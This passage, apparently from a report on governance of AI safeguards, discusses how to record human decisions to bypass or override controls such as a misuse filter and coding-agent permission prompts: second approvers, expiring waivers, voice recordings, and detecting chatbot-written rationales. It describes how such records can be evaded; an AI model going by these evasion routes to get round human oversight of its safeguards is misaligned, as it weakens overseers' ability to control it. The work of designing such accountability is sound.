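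Requiring a second approver also causes delay, because that person may be unavailable at 18:42 on a Thursday. The delay is tolerable for a test that could wait until morning, and in this case it might have been the most useful part of the procedure.

### Waivers that run out

An expiry date on each waiver, enforced by a timer, takes the least effort to add. The main objection is that people will renew waivers without thinking, much as they approve permission prompts.

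When the software in Guarded Commits reuses an earlier approval, it must write a new record that leads back to an original decision, made by a person or by a rule the policy allows. It can't rely on a record that was itself a reuse. The same rule would help with waivers, because "renewed as before" would never be a sufficient reason. Anyone extending the manager's bypass for a fourth week would have to show that her original reason still holds, and it plainly wouldn't if customers could now reach the system.

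### Recording the conversation

The fullest record of how one person persuaded another would be a recording of their conversation. Airliners have carried cockpit voice recorders for decades, and these capture much that a log of the controls can't, including one pilot persuading another to do something.

The use of cockpit voice recordings depends on strict limits. American investigators may publish the relevant parts of a transcript but not the audio, the law restricts access to the recording in lawsuits, and the regulator doesn't use it to fine pilots or suspend their licences. The recordings were also short. When a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the two-hour recorder had overwritten the moment by the time anyone tried to save it. Congress voted that year to extend the recording time to 25 hours. The main American pilots' union has resisted longer recordings without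 stronger safeguards.

Unlike pilots in a cockpit, the manager can take the call on her own phone or walk down the corridor to talk. Recording office calls would therefore probably move the persuasion elsewhere and lose even the phone system's record of it. It would also capture a lot of innocent conversation. Ojewale and colleagues warn that audit logs should not legitimise the surveillance of workers, and they want access to the logs to be recorded too.

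Recording makes more sense for a scheduled meeting about a serious decision, such as whether to restart experiments after a security incident. For an evening phone call, the manager could dictate a one-minute note right after approving the request, saying who called and what she was thinking. Ericsson and Simon's work suggests that she could still report much of this accurately. Dictating the note would take less effort than writing a rationale, and it would be harder to fill with stock phrases.

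### Reasons that software writes

A manager who must write a rationale can ask a chatbot for one. The rationale will be fluent and specific, but it may include reasons she never considered. In one respect this is worse than "CCCC", which a reviewer can see is not a reason.

CHAP's format for overrides offers a partial remedy. It stores the AI system's draft, the person's changes and the final version. If the company's approval screen suggests a rationale, it could store the suggestion and her edits in the same way, so a reviewer could see that she had accepted forty words unchanged. This fails if she pastes in text from her own chatbot account. The wording of the question may matter more. "Who asked you to approve this, and what did they say?" is harder to answer with boilerplate than "Rationale", because a chatbot has no information about the phone call unless she provides it.

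### Matching the record to the decision

Explaining routine overrides would take far more staff time than explaining bypasses. If the company switches off a safeguard five times a month, and three people spend 15 minutes each on the record each time, the records take under four hours a month. A hospital that orders 1,000 medicines a day and gets alerts at the same rate as the Riyadh wards would have 3,230 alerts a day. At 30 seconds each, explaining them would take 27 hours of staff time every day.

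| Measure | Rare, high-stakes bypass | Routine override |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale in the person's own words | Every time | For a sample, and whenever someone wants to comment |
| Snapshot of the evidence | Every time | Automatic, and kept for a shorter time |
| Declared contacts | Everyone who urged an answer | No |
| Recorded objections | Yes, with protection for the objector | A comment box that somebody reads |
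| Independent second approver | When the bypass could affect the public | No |
| Expiry date | Always, with automatic restoration | Only for standing instructions |
| Recorded conversation | Scheduled meetings only | No |

For routine overrides, the most useful data may be what software can collect without asking for a reason. CHAP records what a person changed in an AI system's draft, and an optional mark shows whether the edit improved the wording of a decision or replaced the decision. A high rate of replacements would suggest that the system's judgement is poor, even if nobody explained them.

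Reusing earlier decisions can avoid few reviews, or avoid many but skip cases that people would have decided differently. Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated skipping a review whenever an identical case had come up before. This would have avoided 72% of the reviews of writing suggestions, but the person had decided differently in about 38% of the skipped cases. For code, it would have avoided under 1% of reviews. They also tried a rule that let short, low-risk translations through unreviewed, and roughly 63% of the extra cases it skipped went against what the translator had done. These disagreements aren't necessarily errors, but the stored records let the researchers trace them to that one rule.

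Someone also has to choose which decisions get the fuller record. Seck's system uses software to sort decisions into four levels, from automatic completion to a full stop. In his test, it made two errors and sent both to a person before they took effect, but the test had only 11 cases. Akhtar and Freeman sensibly want a named person to be responsible for the threshold. For safeguards, the company could base the choice on which control is affected, so that switching off the misuse filter always requires the full record, however confident the software or the product lead is.

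A user who clicks "don't ask again" on a coding agent's permission prompt should also have to record a reason and an expiry date, because that click bypasses a safeguard too.
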